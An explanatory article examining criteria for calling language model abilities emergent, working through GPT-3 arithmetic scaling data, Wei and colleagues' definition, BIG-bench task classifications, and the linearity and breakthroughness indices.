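# Criteria for calling a language model ability emergent

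## Scaling curves and three senses of "emergent"

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting it one piece at a time. Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems to appear only in larger models, such as adding three-digit numbers, which smaller models of much the same design cannot do. They took the word from the study of complex systems, where it describes behaviour that is hard to work out from a system's parts, like that of ant colonies or market prices. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this older sense, because programmers design only the network's basic structure and training procedure. The newer usage is narrower and concerns how an ability changes as models get bigger, but it is still loose and covers at least three different patterns.

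### Models, compute and loss

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions of it.

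Researchers measure the work of training in FLOPs, short for floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For their own models Brown and colleagues estimate the total as

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter per token. The network uses one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and four more operations in the backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs.

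Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

Loss falls with training compute in a very regular way, close to a power law. Writing L for loss and C for compute,

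L = a × C^(−b),

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Suppose b is 0.05. Then ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss drops by 11%, and the next tenfold increase takes another 11% off what remains. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b log C. That is the equation of a straight line, and Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, show loss following such a line on logarithmic axes across several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The line cannot go on forever, since text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would have some loss left. But it had not visibly bent by the time of GPT-3: Brown and colleagues followed it through two further orders of magnitude of compute and saw at most a slight departure.

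But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny share of that text. The score on sums can therefore jump while the average changes smoothly, and Ganguli and colleagues argue that some specific abilities behave this way.

### Reading a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots task performance against model scale, with one point per model. The horizontal axis, called the scale axis, may show parameters, training compute or pre-training loss. The points usually come from a single model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe and data. The GPT-3 family, for example, has eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute grows in proportion to parameters and the curve has the same shape whichever of the two is on the scale axis.

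The vertical axis shows a test score, which in this literature usually comes from few-shot prompting. The tester puts worked examples into the model's input, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and then adds a new question for the model to complete. The examples show the model what the task is without changing its parameters. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction.

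Readers also need to know the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. It is 25% on questions with four answer options, 20% on the five-option analogy questions that Brown and colleagues took from an American college entrance exam, and about 0% when the model has to write out the answer. A score of 25% is therefore no evidence of ability on a four-option test but quite good evidence on an arithmetic test with written answers.

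The scale axis is nearly always logarithmic. On an ordinary axis running up to 175 billion parameters, the seven smaller GPT-3 models would all sit in the leftmost 8% of the plot. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes up as much room as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. This affects how steep a curve looks. A straight line on such a plot means that every tenfold increase in scale adds the same number of points to the score. Because the first of those two steps adds 9 billion parameters and the second adds 90 billion, the same scores on an ordinary axis would rise steeply at first and then flatten out.

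### Absent then present, sharp, unpredicted

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Most later work starts from this definition. Taken literally, it describes the two ends of a scaling curve, with performance near chance for the smaller models and clearly above chance for the larger ones.

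A second meaning is that performance rises sharply, so that a small increase in scale takes it from low to high in the middle of the curve. The third is that nobody could have predicted the rise from smaller models. CSET observes that the formal definition in Wei and colleagues mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although readers generally take both to be central to the paper's claims.

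The label matters because researchers report abilities they call emergent as surprises and other abilities as ordinary progress. Surprises carry more weight in debates about risk because a dangerous ability that appears without warning leaves little time to prepare.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the three meanings can differ. Five models, each ten times the size of the one before, take a test with free-form answers, where random guessing would score about 0%. A forecaster sees the scores of the three smallest models and has to predict those of the two largest.

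| Invented curve (scores in %) | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B | Absent, then present? | Sharp? | Forecast missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | yes | no | no |
| Jump, forecast | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 100 | yes | yes | no |
| Jump, not forecast | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| Late acceleration | 30 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 70 | no | no | yes |

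The steady climb starts at chance and ends far above it, so it meets the literal definition of emergent. Yet the score rises by the same 15 points with every tenfold increase in scale, and a straight line through the first three results predicts the last two exactly. The climb counts as emergent only because the developer's smallest model was too small to score above chance.

The two jumps have identical scores, but the forecasters use different methods. Someone who sees only 0, 0 and 2 will probably extend the flat line, predict a few percent for the 100-billion model and be wrong by more than 90 points. A more careful forecaster could measure, for each question, the gap between the log probability the model gives the correct answer and the log probability it gives the most probable wrong answer. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gets the question right exactly when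 this gap is above zero. Suppose the average gap is −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5 for the three small models. It rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in parameters, so it should reach +0.5 at 100 billion.

Suppose the gaps for individual questions follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At 10 billion parameters, the average gap is two standard deviations below zero, so about 2% of questions have a gap above zero. At 100 billion, the average is two standard deviations above zero, and about 98% do. The forecaster has therefore predicted both the jump and the model size at which it would occur while the scores were still flat.

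Whether an ability was unpredictable depends on the forecasting method as well as the scaling curve, so a claim that it was unpredictable is incomplete without the method.

The last row shows that unpredictability does not require a jump either. The smallest model already has the ability, at 30%. A straight line through the first three points predicts 45% and 50% for the next two, but the real scores are 10 and 20 points higher. Yet the steepest part of this curve gains 15 points per tenfold increase, the same as the steady climb, so if the steady climb counts as gradual, this curve does too.

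Real tasks can show the steady climb. In one word puzzle from the GPT-3 paper, the model must recover a word whose letters have all been scrambled except the first two and last two. With few-shot prompting, the eight models score 1.9, 4.8, 7.6, 9.9, 12.6, 18.9, 25.6 and 39.7%, from smallest to largest. The rise gets steeper towards the end, but every model improves on the one before it, and Brown and colleagues describe the improvement as generally smooth. The smallest model can be said to lack the ability only if a score of 1.9% is treated as equivalent to zero.

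### GPT-3 and three-digit addition

The most familiar example of an apparent jump comes from the same eight models. Ganguli and colleagues report that models below 6 billion parameters add three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion model 80%. The GPT-3 paper gives results for all eight. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of the form "What is 556 plus 497?" and gave credit only when the whole answer was correct. The few-shot prompts contained 50 worked examples. The numbers of correct answers in the table below are calculated from the few-shot percentages.

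| Parameters | Training FLOPs | Few-shot score | Correct out of 2,000 | One-shot score | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% | 3 | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 350M | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% | 9 | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| 760M | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 0.30% | 6 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 1.3B | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 0.55% | 11 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 2.7B | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 0.75% | 15 | 0.45% | 0.10% |
| 6.7B | 1.20 × 10²² | 0.90% | 18 | 0.95% | 0.25% |
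| 13B | 2.31 × 10²² | 8.40% | 168 | 15.4% | 1.40% |
| 175B | 3.14 × 10²³ | 80.4% | 1,608 | 65.5% | 34.2% |

The top score is unlikely to be the result of memorised answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 addition problems and found only 17. They also found that the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake one would expect if it was attempting the sum.

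The ability very nearly goes from absent to present across the series. Chance is slightly above zero, because the most common sum of two random numbers between 0 and 999 is 999, and always answering 999 would be right about twice in 2,000 tries. The smallest model got 3 right, which is not meaningfully better. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18, which is useless as arithmetic but probably more than luck, so a strict reader could say the ability was already faintly present.

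The rise is sharp compared with the trend among smaller models. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, the few-shot score gains about 0.4 points per tenfold increase in size. The rate is about 26 points from 6.7 to 13 billion and about 64 from 13 to 175 billion. The last rate is an average over a wide gap. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, and with no model in between, it is unclear where in that range the score climbed. The score also depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model does better with one worked example than with 50, and with none it scores 1.4%, so a tester who used only zero-shot prompts would have seen almost no ability before the largest model.

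The series is most ambiguous about whether the ability was predictable. A straight line through the scores of the 125-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models, with model size on a logarithmic axis, reaches about 1.5% at 175 billion parameters, where the true score was 80.4%. Someone who also had the 13-billion model's score, and extended the line from the 6.7-billion model through it, would have predicted about 38%. That is less than half the true score, but it is a forecast that GPT-3 would be able to do a good deal of three-digit addition.

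## Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Their table of examples lists three-digit addition as emerging in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which got 8.4% of the sums right. To apply the definition to a scaling curve, researchers first have to decide what an ability is, which models count as smaller, and how high a score must be before the ability counts as present.

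### What the terms cover

In practice, an ability is a score on a particular test with a particular kind of prompt. Some tests are narrow, such as unscrambling a word, while others are very broad. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams on 57 topics, including history, mathematics and law. Wei and colleagues treat GPT-3's average score across all 57 as one ability, which appears at 175 billion parameters.

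Whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on the model family and the version of the test. TruthfulQA measures whether a model answers questions truthfully, and its designers picked questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong. No GPT-3 model beat chance on it. In DeepMind's Gopher family, the smaller models also failed to beat chance, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points above it. Wei and colleagues therefore list truthfulness as emergent in Gopher. However, they classify a version of TruthfulQA from another collection of tests as a task on which models beat chance but do not improve with scale.

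"Smaller" usually means less training compute, though Wei and colleagues also plot parameter counts. A model can be smaller by one measure but not the other. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much compute to train. Comparisons across model families are a bigger problem. A 62-billion-parameter model from Google's PaLM family beats chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 does not, so the definition works best within a single family.

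Whether an ability counts as emergent under this definition depends on how small the smallest model is. A network with a few dozen parameters can do almost nothing, so nearly every ability is absent from some possible smaller model. Google's LaMDA family starts at 2.1 million parameters and PaLM at 8 billion. One arithmetic task that Wei and colleagues examined emerges at about 1 billion, so a tester with only PaLM models would probably have found the ability even in the smallest one. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, imagines developers who only ever build large models. They would never see a smaller model fail, so none of their models' abilities would count as emergent, although the abilities themselves would be the same.

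### Tasks and techniques

Wei and colleagues use two working versions of the definition. In the version for few-shot prompted tasks, the ability to do a task is emergent when models score at chance level up to some scale and well above chance beyond it.

Under the version for techniques, a method of prompting or finetuning (further training on chosen examples) is emergent if it makes no difference to a model's performance, or harms it, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beats ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ training FLOPs. Finetuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and began to help only at around ten times that size. Finetuning a model to write its working on a "scratchpad" helps with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters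 upwards. That is about a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, so an ability can be emergent even if it appears in fairly small models.

The version for techniques is also much easier to satisfy. A task score has to end up well above chance, but a technique only has to start helping, by any margin. Take some invented scores:

| Invented scores (%) | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
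| Without the technique | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| With the technique | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Benefit (points) | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 |

The technique lowers performance in the two smallest models, makes no difference at 10 billion parameters and helps from 100 billion, so it is emergent by this criterion. But the change is neither sudden nor surprising. The technique's effect rises by the same 5 points with each step up in model size, so a straight line through the results for the two smallest models would have predicted exactly where it would start to help.

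### Whether unpredictability follows

In their fuller definition, Wei and colleagues add that "thus they cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from smaller models. They treat unpredictability as a consequence of an ability's absence in smaller models, but it follows only under fairly strict conditions.

If every model a forecaster has seen scores at chance, and the forecaster uses only those scores, then the forecaster can't predict a later rise, because extending the scores predicts chance at every larger scale. The rise may be predictable if the forecaster has seen models on both sides of the onset, as in the steady climb from 0 to 60%, or also looks at the probabilities the models assign to answers. Wei and colleagues looked at those probabilities for six of their emergent tasks and found improvement while the scores were still flat, though they say this did not let them predict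 when the scores would rise.

If an ability is absent in small models, simple extrapolation from their performance won't predict it, though other methods might. The phrase "simply extrapolating" more or less limits the claim to that one method, but the paper's abstract goes further and calls emergent abilities unpredictable. Wei separates the two ideas better in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He defines emergent abilities only by their absence in smaller models and presence in larger ones, and gives the difficulty of predicting them as one of several reasons they are notable. Unpredictability is then a finding about particular abilities, which further work could overturn.

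Emergent abilities may also be unpredictable in a looser sense, whatever the curves look like. Developers do not choose in advance which tasks a model will learn from its training text, and Wei and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities remain unpredictable in this sense as long as researchers cannot say which scores will jump, or when. This may well be right, but it is a claim about the state of forecasting and does not follow from the definition.

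The definition doesn't require a sharp rise either. Wei and colleagues come closer to requiring one when they describe performance as staying near random until "a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rising to substantially above random. They compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. But their description doesn't specify how steep the rise must be. A curve that stays at zero for three models and then gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in scale has a threshold and ends well above chance without ever making a sudden jump.

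The authors evidently meant to exclude gradual improvement. In a reply to reviewers that Havlík quotes, they give abilities that "arise smoothly" with scale as examples of abilities that are not emergent. Under the definition as written, however, an ability that improves steadily from zero is emergent.

### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

Wei and colleagues applied the label most widely to BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Using the few-shot version of the definition, they sorted all 210 tasks by eye, separating emergent tasks from those that improved smoothly. They conceded that "near-random" is subjective, but argued that any fixed rule would have been just as subjective. Two of them worked through the tasks together and were confident that they agreed on every task they labelled emergent. They did not sort the tasks separately and compare results,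 so there is no agreement rate to suggest how often another pair of readers would have reached the same verdicts.

Their appendix names every task in each category. Counting the names gives these totals:

| Category | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Flat (no model better than random) | 45 | 21% |
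| Other | 40 | 19% |

The two emergent groups together contain 67 tasks, about a third of the collection and slightly more than the smooth group. Another 40 tasks, nearly a fifth, fit neither the definition nor its obvious alternatives. On 27 of these, models beat chance but their scores have no clear relation to size, and on five, models get worse as they grow. Three tasks have too few examples to judge, and three have incomplete results.

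The list of 67 tasks omits "arithmetic", although the paper describes it as emergent. According to the appendix, the task was emergent at 1 billion parameters, which matched none of the categories. The category for GPT-3 and LaMDA was meant for tasks that stayed near random until the largest model of either family. The paper did not apply this rule strictly. It puts "modified arithmetic" in that category, but elsewhere dates the task's rise to 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and 68 billion in LaMDA, well below the largest model in each case.

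Choices like these affect what the totals seem to show. Wei and colleagues used the task writers' keywords to look for kinds of task that are especially likely to be emergent. The shares of emergent tasks were highest for analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word is intended), truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding, but Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend. They were surprised that arithmetic and mathematics had low shares, since some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic. The shares may be low partly because they put "arithmetic" among the leftovers and five variants of a "simple arithmetic" task in the smooth group. Most keywords also had fewer than 20 tasks, and moving one task changes the share for a keyword with 15 by almost 7 percentage points.

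Other researchers have classified some of the same curves differently. The appendix lists a task about the periodic table as smoothly increasing, but the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the creators of BIG-bench used their own numerical index to identify it as a task with a sudden rise.

### Where "near-random" ends

Any test score is partly luck, and on a short test luck can hide a weak ability completely. One of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues call emergent, on logical arguments, has only 32 items, and they note that this may make its results noisy. Consider a test of that length with four answer options, so that the chance level is 25%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from its true value, is

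√(0.25 × 0.75 / 32) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percentage points. A pure guesser expects 8 right answers but will get 13 or more about 4% of the time. A cautious tester might therefore say that the ability is present only at 13 or above, which is a score of 41%. Now take a model whose true accuracy is 35%, clearly better than guessing. It will fall short of 13 in about 69% of tests. The tester will usually record the ability as absent, and if the next model in the family has a true accuracy of 60%, the curve will appear to leave chance all at once. With 2,000 items the standard error shrinks to about 1 point, and nobody would mistake the 35% model for a guesser.

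A larger test does not determine how much ability is enough, though. The GPT-3 addition test had 2,000 problems, and the scale at which the ability appears still depends on the cut-off. The lowest cut-off in the table below is 0.4%, or 8 right answers. Guessing would get about 2 right on average, and 8 or more only about once in 900 tests.

| Cut-off for "present" | Few-shot (50 examples) | One-shot | Zero-shot |
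|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (more than luck) | 350M | 2.7B | 13B |
| 5% | 13B | 13B | 175B |
| 50% | 175B | 175B | not reached |

Depending on the cut-off score, three-digit addition with few-shot prompts appears in GPT-3 at 350 million, 13 billion or 175 billion parameters, a 500-fold range from the same set of scores. Under the lowest cut-off, the ability appears at 350 million parameters, disappears in the next model up, which has 760 million parameters and scores 0.3%, and then returns. Under a 50% cut-off, three-digit addition with zero-shot prompts is not emergent in GPT-3.

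Wei and colleagues place the emergence of the ability at 13 billion parameters, which implies that they consider a score of 8.4% far enough above zero to count. That is defensible, since it is more than 80 times the score expected from guessing, but it also means that the ability is "present" in a model that gets eleven sums in twelve wrong. They were stricter about Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would get half right. GPT-3 got about 55% with few-shot prompts, but they still recorded the ability as absent because the small advantage did not seem to come from scale and disappeared on a separate set of questions. These reasons are sensible, but they involve judgements about the evidence beyond whether a score passes a cut-off.

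### A low score and a proven limit

GPT-3 failed on Word in Context. Brown and colleagues thought its one-directional design might be to blame and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same one-directional design, and at 540 billion parameters it beat chance. GPT-3's failure therefore did not show that one-directional models were incapable of the task.

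To show that, a researcher needs an argument about what a network can compute, whatever its training. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, gives one for a simple puzzle. A model reads a chain of statements such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b" and has to give the value of the last letter. The model is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, which passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from other positions. Muşat proves that a transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow a chain of D steps.

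The proof puts the relevant positions in the order of the chain. At first each position holds two pieces of information, a symbol and its place in the text, and shares one piece with each neighbour. In one layer a position can take in everything held by the positions it shares something with. Its unbroken run of information can therefore grow from 2 pieces to 4, then 10, then 28, and in general to at most 3ᵗ + 1 after t layers. For a chain of D steps, the last position in the text, where the model has to give its answer, needs 2D + 1 pieces to reach the end of the chain, so 3ᵗ must be at least 2D. A chain of five steps needs at least three layers, because 2D is 10 and two layers allow only 3² = 9. A two-layer network would do no better than guessing on such a chain, however long it was trained.

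The result depends on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a position collects all the information from any position it attends to. A network that fails under this assumption would also fail with less information. The second is that a position can attend to another only if they already share some information. This is questionable because attention in a real transformer gives at least a little weight to every position it can access. Information could in principle leak along other routes, so the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised form of attention.

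Muşat's experiments show that a low score is weak evidence of low capacity. He trained 64 small transformers on three-step chains, eight at each depth from one to eight layers, and gave them only the final answer to learn from. All 64 failed. The theorem requires two layers for three steps, so it explains the failure of the eight single-layer networks but not the other 56. When the training targets included every intermediate step, networks learned chains, and deeper ones could learn longer chains. A tester who saw only the 64 failures would have recorded the ability as absent at every depth, though in most of the networks the cause may have been the training method.

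Muşat offers minimum depth as a possible explanation of emergent abilities in large models, and as a reply to the view that they are an illusion created by the choice of scoring rule. The reply partly succeeds. If the theorem holds, some absences are real, because changing the scoring rule cannot supply an answer that never reaches the last position. But the theorem does not predict how steeply scores rise once a network is deep enough. The required depth also grows very slowly, and twelve layers meet the theorem's minimum for chains of 265,720 steps. This limit therefore seems unlikely to explain the jumps between models with billions of parameters, which usually have more than twelve layers and are tested on questions that need far fewer steps.

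### The objection from complex-systems science

A new ability may not deserve the word "emergent" even if it is real and well measured. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that in complex-systems science the term refers to a change in a system's organisation that makes a simpler description of it possible. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water will flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Scientists call this coarse-graining. For a language model, it would mean finding a small number of internal variables that explain and predict the model's behaviour without reference to its billions of parameters.

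By this standard, emergence does not require a jump in scores, because the simpler description can arrive gradually. Nor is a jump enough to show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only when complete. Its performance jumps when the programmer adds the last control loop, but nobody would call that emergence. They suspect that language models are more like the program than the water, since training adjusts every part of the network to reproduce patterns in human text. If training has in effect programmed an ability, its appearance in a larger model may just mean that the program is now complete.

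Krakauer and colleagues name five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new organisation that comes with growing size, an abrupt transition to a new organisation, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and skills that carry over to different tasks. A scaling curve shows none of these directly, and a model can be a candidate for emergence without one. Researchers trained a transformer only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. They did not compare model sizes, so Wei and colleagues' definition cannot be applied. Krakauer and colleagues treat the result as a possible case of emergence, though they think the evidence that the network relies on its board representation is weak.

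Defenders of the working definition have some good answers to its critics. Krakauer and colleagues admit that science has no single accepted definition of emergence, and Wei and colleagues say that they are choosing a narrow meaning for a broad word. Critics from the complex-systems side also disagree about what their own standard implies. Havlík also objects that the definition describes outward behaviour and ignores internal mechanisms, but he concludes that the abilities of neural networks are emergent anyway, because nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons.

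The defender can also point out that testers can apply the working definition today. It needs only test scores, which outsiders can collect without seeing inside a model, and it addresses what people want to know, which is whether a bigger model will do things that a smaller one cannot. The stricter standard is much harder to apply. Berti and colleagues favour it, but they say that research into how networks work is only beginning to supply the evidence for a handful of abilities. They also say that most of the 137 abilities they credit Wei and colleagues with cataloguing remain untested.

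These answers defend the definition better than they defend the comparisons with physics that accompany it. Wei and colleagues trace their idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and compare the rise in scores to a phase transition. Water changes phase when a single quantity, such as temperature, changes, and physicists can describe how the arrangement of molecules differs between phases. Model scale combines many things that change together, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that language model abilities have distinct phases. People don't have to answer these objections if they use "emergent" only to mean absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but they need evidence from inside the network if they also claim that it has reorganised itself.

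## The BIG-bench linearity and breakthroughness scores

People who sort scaling curves by eye may disagree, but a formula gives them the same answer from the same scores. "Beyond the Imitation Game," the 2022 paper that introduced BIG-bench, proposes two such formulas. Linearity is meant to be high when performance improves reliably with model size, and breakthroughness when performance stays low up to some critical size and then jumps.

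### The formulas

Both indices use the scores of a series of models, ordered from smallest to largest. A step is the difference between the scores of two neighbouring models, so eight models give seven steps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas in an appendix. In words, they are

linearity = signed range / √(mean of the squared steps)

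breakthroughness = signed range / √(median of the squared steps)

and, with y standing for the list of scores,

signed range = sign(arg max y − arg min y) × (max y − min y).

Here max y and min y are the highest and lowest scores, and arg max y and arg min y are their positions in the series. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same formula for breakthroughness but calls it the "emergence score".

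The signed range is the gap between the best and worst scores. It is positive if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one and negative if it is smaller, which can happen when performance gets worse with scale.

The two denominators measure a typical step in different ways. Squaring makes a fall of 5 points count as much as a rise of 5, and taking the square root converts the result back into points. The root median squared step is the middle value when the step sizes are ranked, or a value between the two middle ones if the number of steps is even.

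Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100, with a root of 10. The mean square is 1,675, with a root of 40.9. The range is 85 points, so

breakthroughness = 85 / 10 = 8.5

linearity = 85 / 40.9 ≈ 2.1.

If the models' scores had risen from 5% to 90% in three equal steps of 28.3 points, both denominators would have been 28.3 and both indices would have been 3.

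If the largest model had scored 30% instead of 90%, the steps would have been 5, 10 and 10 points, and the median step would still have been 10, because the median does not depend on the size of the largest step. Raising the top score from 30% to 90% therefore increases the range from 25 to 85 points without changing the denominator, so breakthroughness rises from 2.5 to 8.5. Linearity uses the mean of the squared steps, which depends mostly on the largest step. The 70-point step contributes 4,900 of the 5,025 in the total. The root mean squared step grows from 8.7 to 40.9, proportionally more than the range, so linearity falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

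### Reading the two scores together

Linearity is at most the number of steps, and equals it only when all the steps are equal. For a curve that never falls, the minimum is the square root of the number of steps, which occurs when a single step accounts for the whole rise. Four models give three steps, so such a curve scores between 1.7 and 3, and the 2.1 in the example is in the lower part of that range. Breakthroughness has no upper limit. If more than half of the steps are zero, it is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

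Some invented results for families of four models show what the indices pick up:

| Scores, smallest model to largest (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 33.3, 61.7, 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 5, 75, 85, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 0, 0, 50, 100 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10, 60, 20, 70 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The curve 5, 75, 85, 90 has the same steps as Berti and colleagues' example, but in the opposite order. Both indices are the same for the two curves because neither formula depends on where in the series a step occurs. Yet the second-smallest model already scores 75%, so performance does not stay low until a critical size. It would be more natural to say that the ability appears early and then levels off.

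The curve 0, 0, 50, 100 clearly shows an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Its breakthroughness is 2, lower than a straight line's, because two of its three steps are 50 points, which makes the median step 50. Breakthroughness works as intended only when fewer than half of the steps are large.

The last curve zigzags and has the lowest linearity in the table. A low linearity score alone therefore doesn't show that performance jumped, because erratic results also lower the score. Low linearity combined with high breakthroughness is better evidence of a jump.

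### How many models, and how far apart

A straight line with eight equal steps scores 8 on both indices. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% give almost the same breakthroughness, 8.5, even though the last step alone gains 70 points. The two values are close because the straight line comes from nine models and the other curve from four. Breakthroughness scores are therefore not comparable between families with different numbers of models.

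A fairly smooth curve from real results can also score higher than a jump. On the GPT-3 word puzzle with scrambled letters, the range across eight models is 37.8 points and the median step is 2.9, which gives a breakthroughness of 13. Berti and colleagues' example of a jump, which has four models, scores lower.

Dividing breakthroughness by the number of steps would give any straight line a score of 1, the word puzzle 1.9 and the four-model jump 2.8, which is a sensible order. But it would not fix the index's other weaknesses.

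The formulas use model sizes only to put the models in order, so it makes no difference whether a model is twice or a hundred times the size of the one before it. Suppose nine models, each ten times larger than the last, score 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80%. If the developer publishes results only for the four smallest and the largest, the scores are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 80%. Linearity is then 3.0 and breakthroughness is 8, whereas four equal steps would give 4 for both. The published curve appears to jump, but all five points lie on a straight line when the scale axis is logarithmic.

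GPT-3's few-shot score on three-digit addition rises almost ten times as much from the second-largest model to the largest as it does from the third-largest to the second-largest, but only about two and a half times as steeply per tenfold increase in model size. Breakthroughness and linearity reflect only the first ratio, because they use the differences in score between successive models and ignore how far apart the models are in size.

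### When most of the models fail

Breakthroughness is least stable when many models in a row fail and then one or two succeed, which is the case where researchers most want to use it. The median step is then a difference between two failing models, which is mostly noise.

On three-digit addition with few-shot prompts, the number of correct sums out of 2,000 changes by 6, −3, 5, 4, 3, 150 and 1,440 between successive GPT-3 models, of which there are eight. The median size of these changes, ignoring sign, is 5. The range is 1,605 sums, so breakthroughness is 1,605 / 5 = 321. Linearity is 2.9, not far above the 2.6 that a curve would score if its whole rise came in one of the seven steps.

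The denominator of 321 is a difference of five sums between models that can hardly add. If all six models up to 6.7 billion parameters had the same ability and each got 10 sums right on average, the difference between two neighbouring models would still have a standard deviation of about 4.5 sums. Chance alone could easily have produced the median step.

In the table below, the scores of the five models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters differ from the original scores by no more than their standard error, which is about 2 sums for the model that got 6 right and about 4 for the model that got 18. The other three scores are unchanged.

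| Sums right, 125M to 6.7B models | Median step | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 6, 11, 15, 18 (as measured) | 5 | 2.9 | 321 |
| 3, 8, 8, 10, 12, 14 (more even) | 2 | 2.9 | 802.5 |
| 3, 11, 4, 14, 12, 22 (more uneven) | 10 | 2.9 | 160.5 |

Breakthroughness varies by a factor of five, although the rise to 80% is unchanged. The altered scores are deliberately extreme, and repeating the test would probably give something in between. Linearity hardly changes, because the two large steps account for nearly all of the mean square.

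The index is even more fragile with zero-shot prompts. The eight models got 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 5, 28 and 684 sums right. The median step is one sum, so breakthroughness is 683, more than twice the few-shot figure, even though the largest model reaches only 34% accuracy, compared with 80% with few-shot prompts. If the 760-million-parameter model had got 2 sums right instead of 1, the median step would have been zero and the score undefined.

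A longer test would reduce the noise, but the score would still depend on models that cannot do the task. If the true accuracy of the failing models rose by 0.1 points at each step, breakthroughness would be twice as high as with rises of 0.2 points. Few people would care about that difference when the largest model scores 80%.

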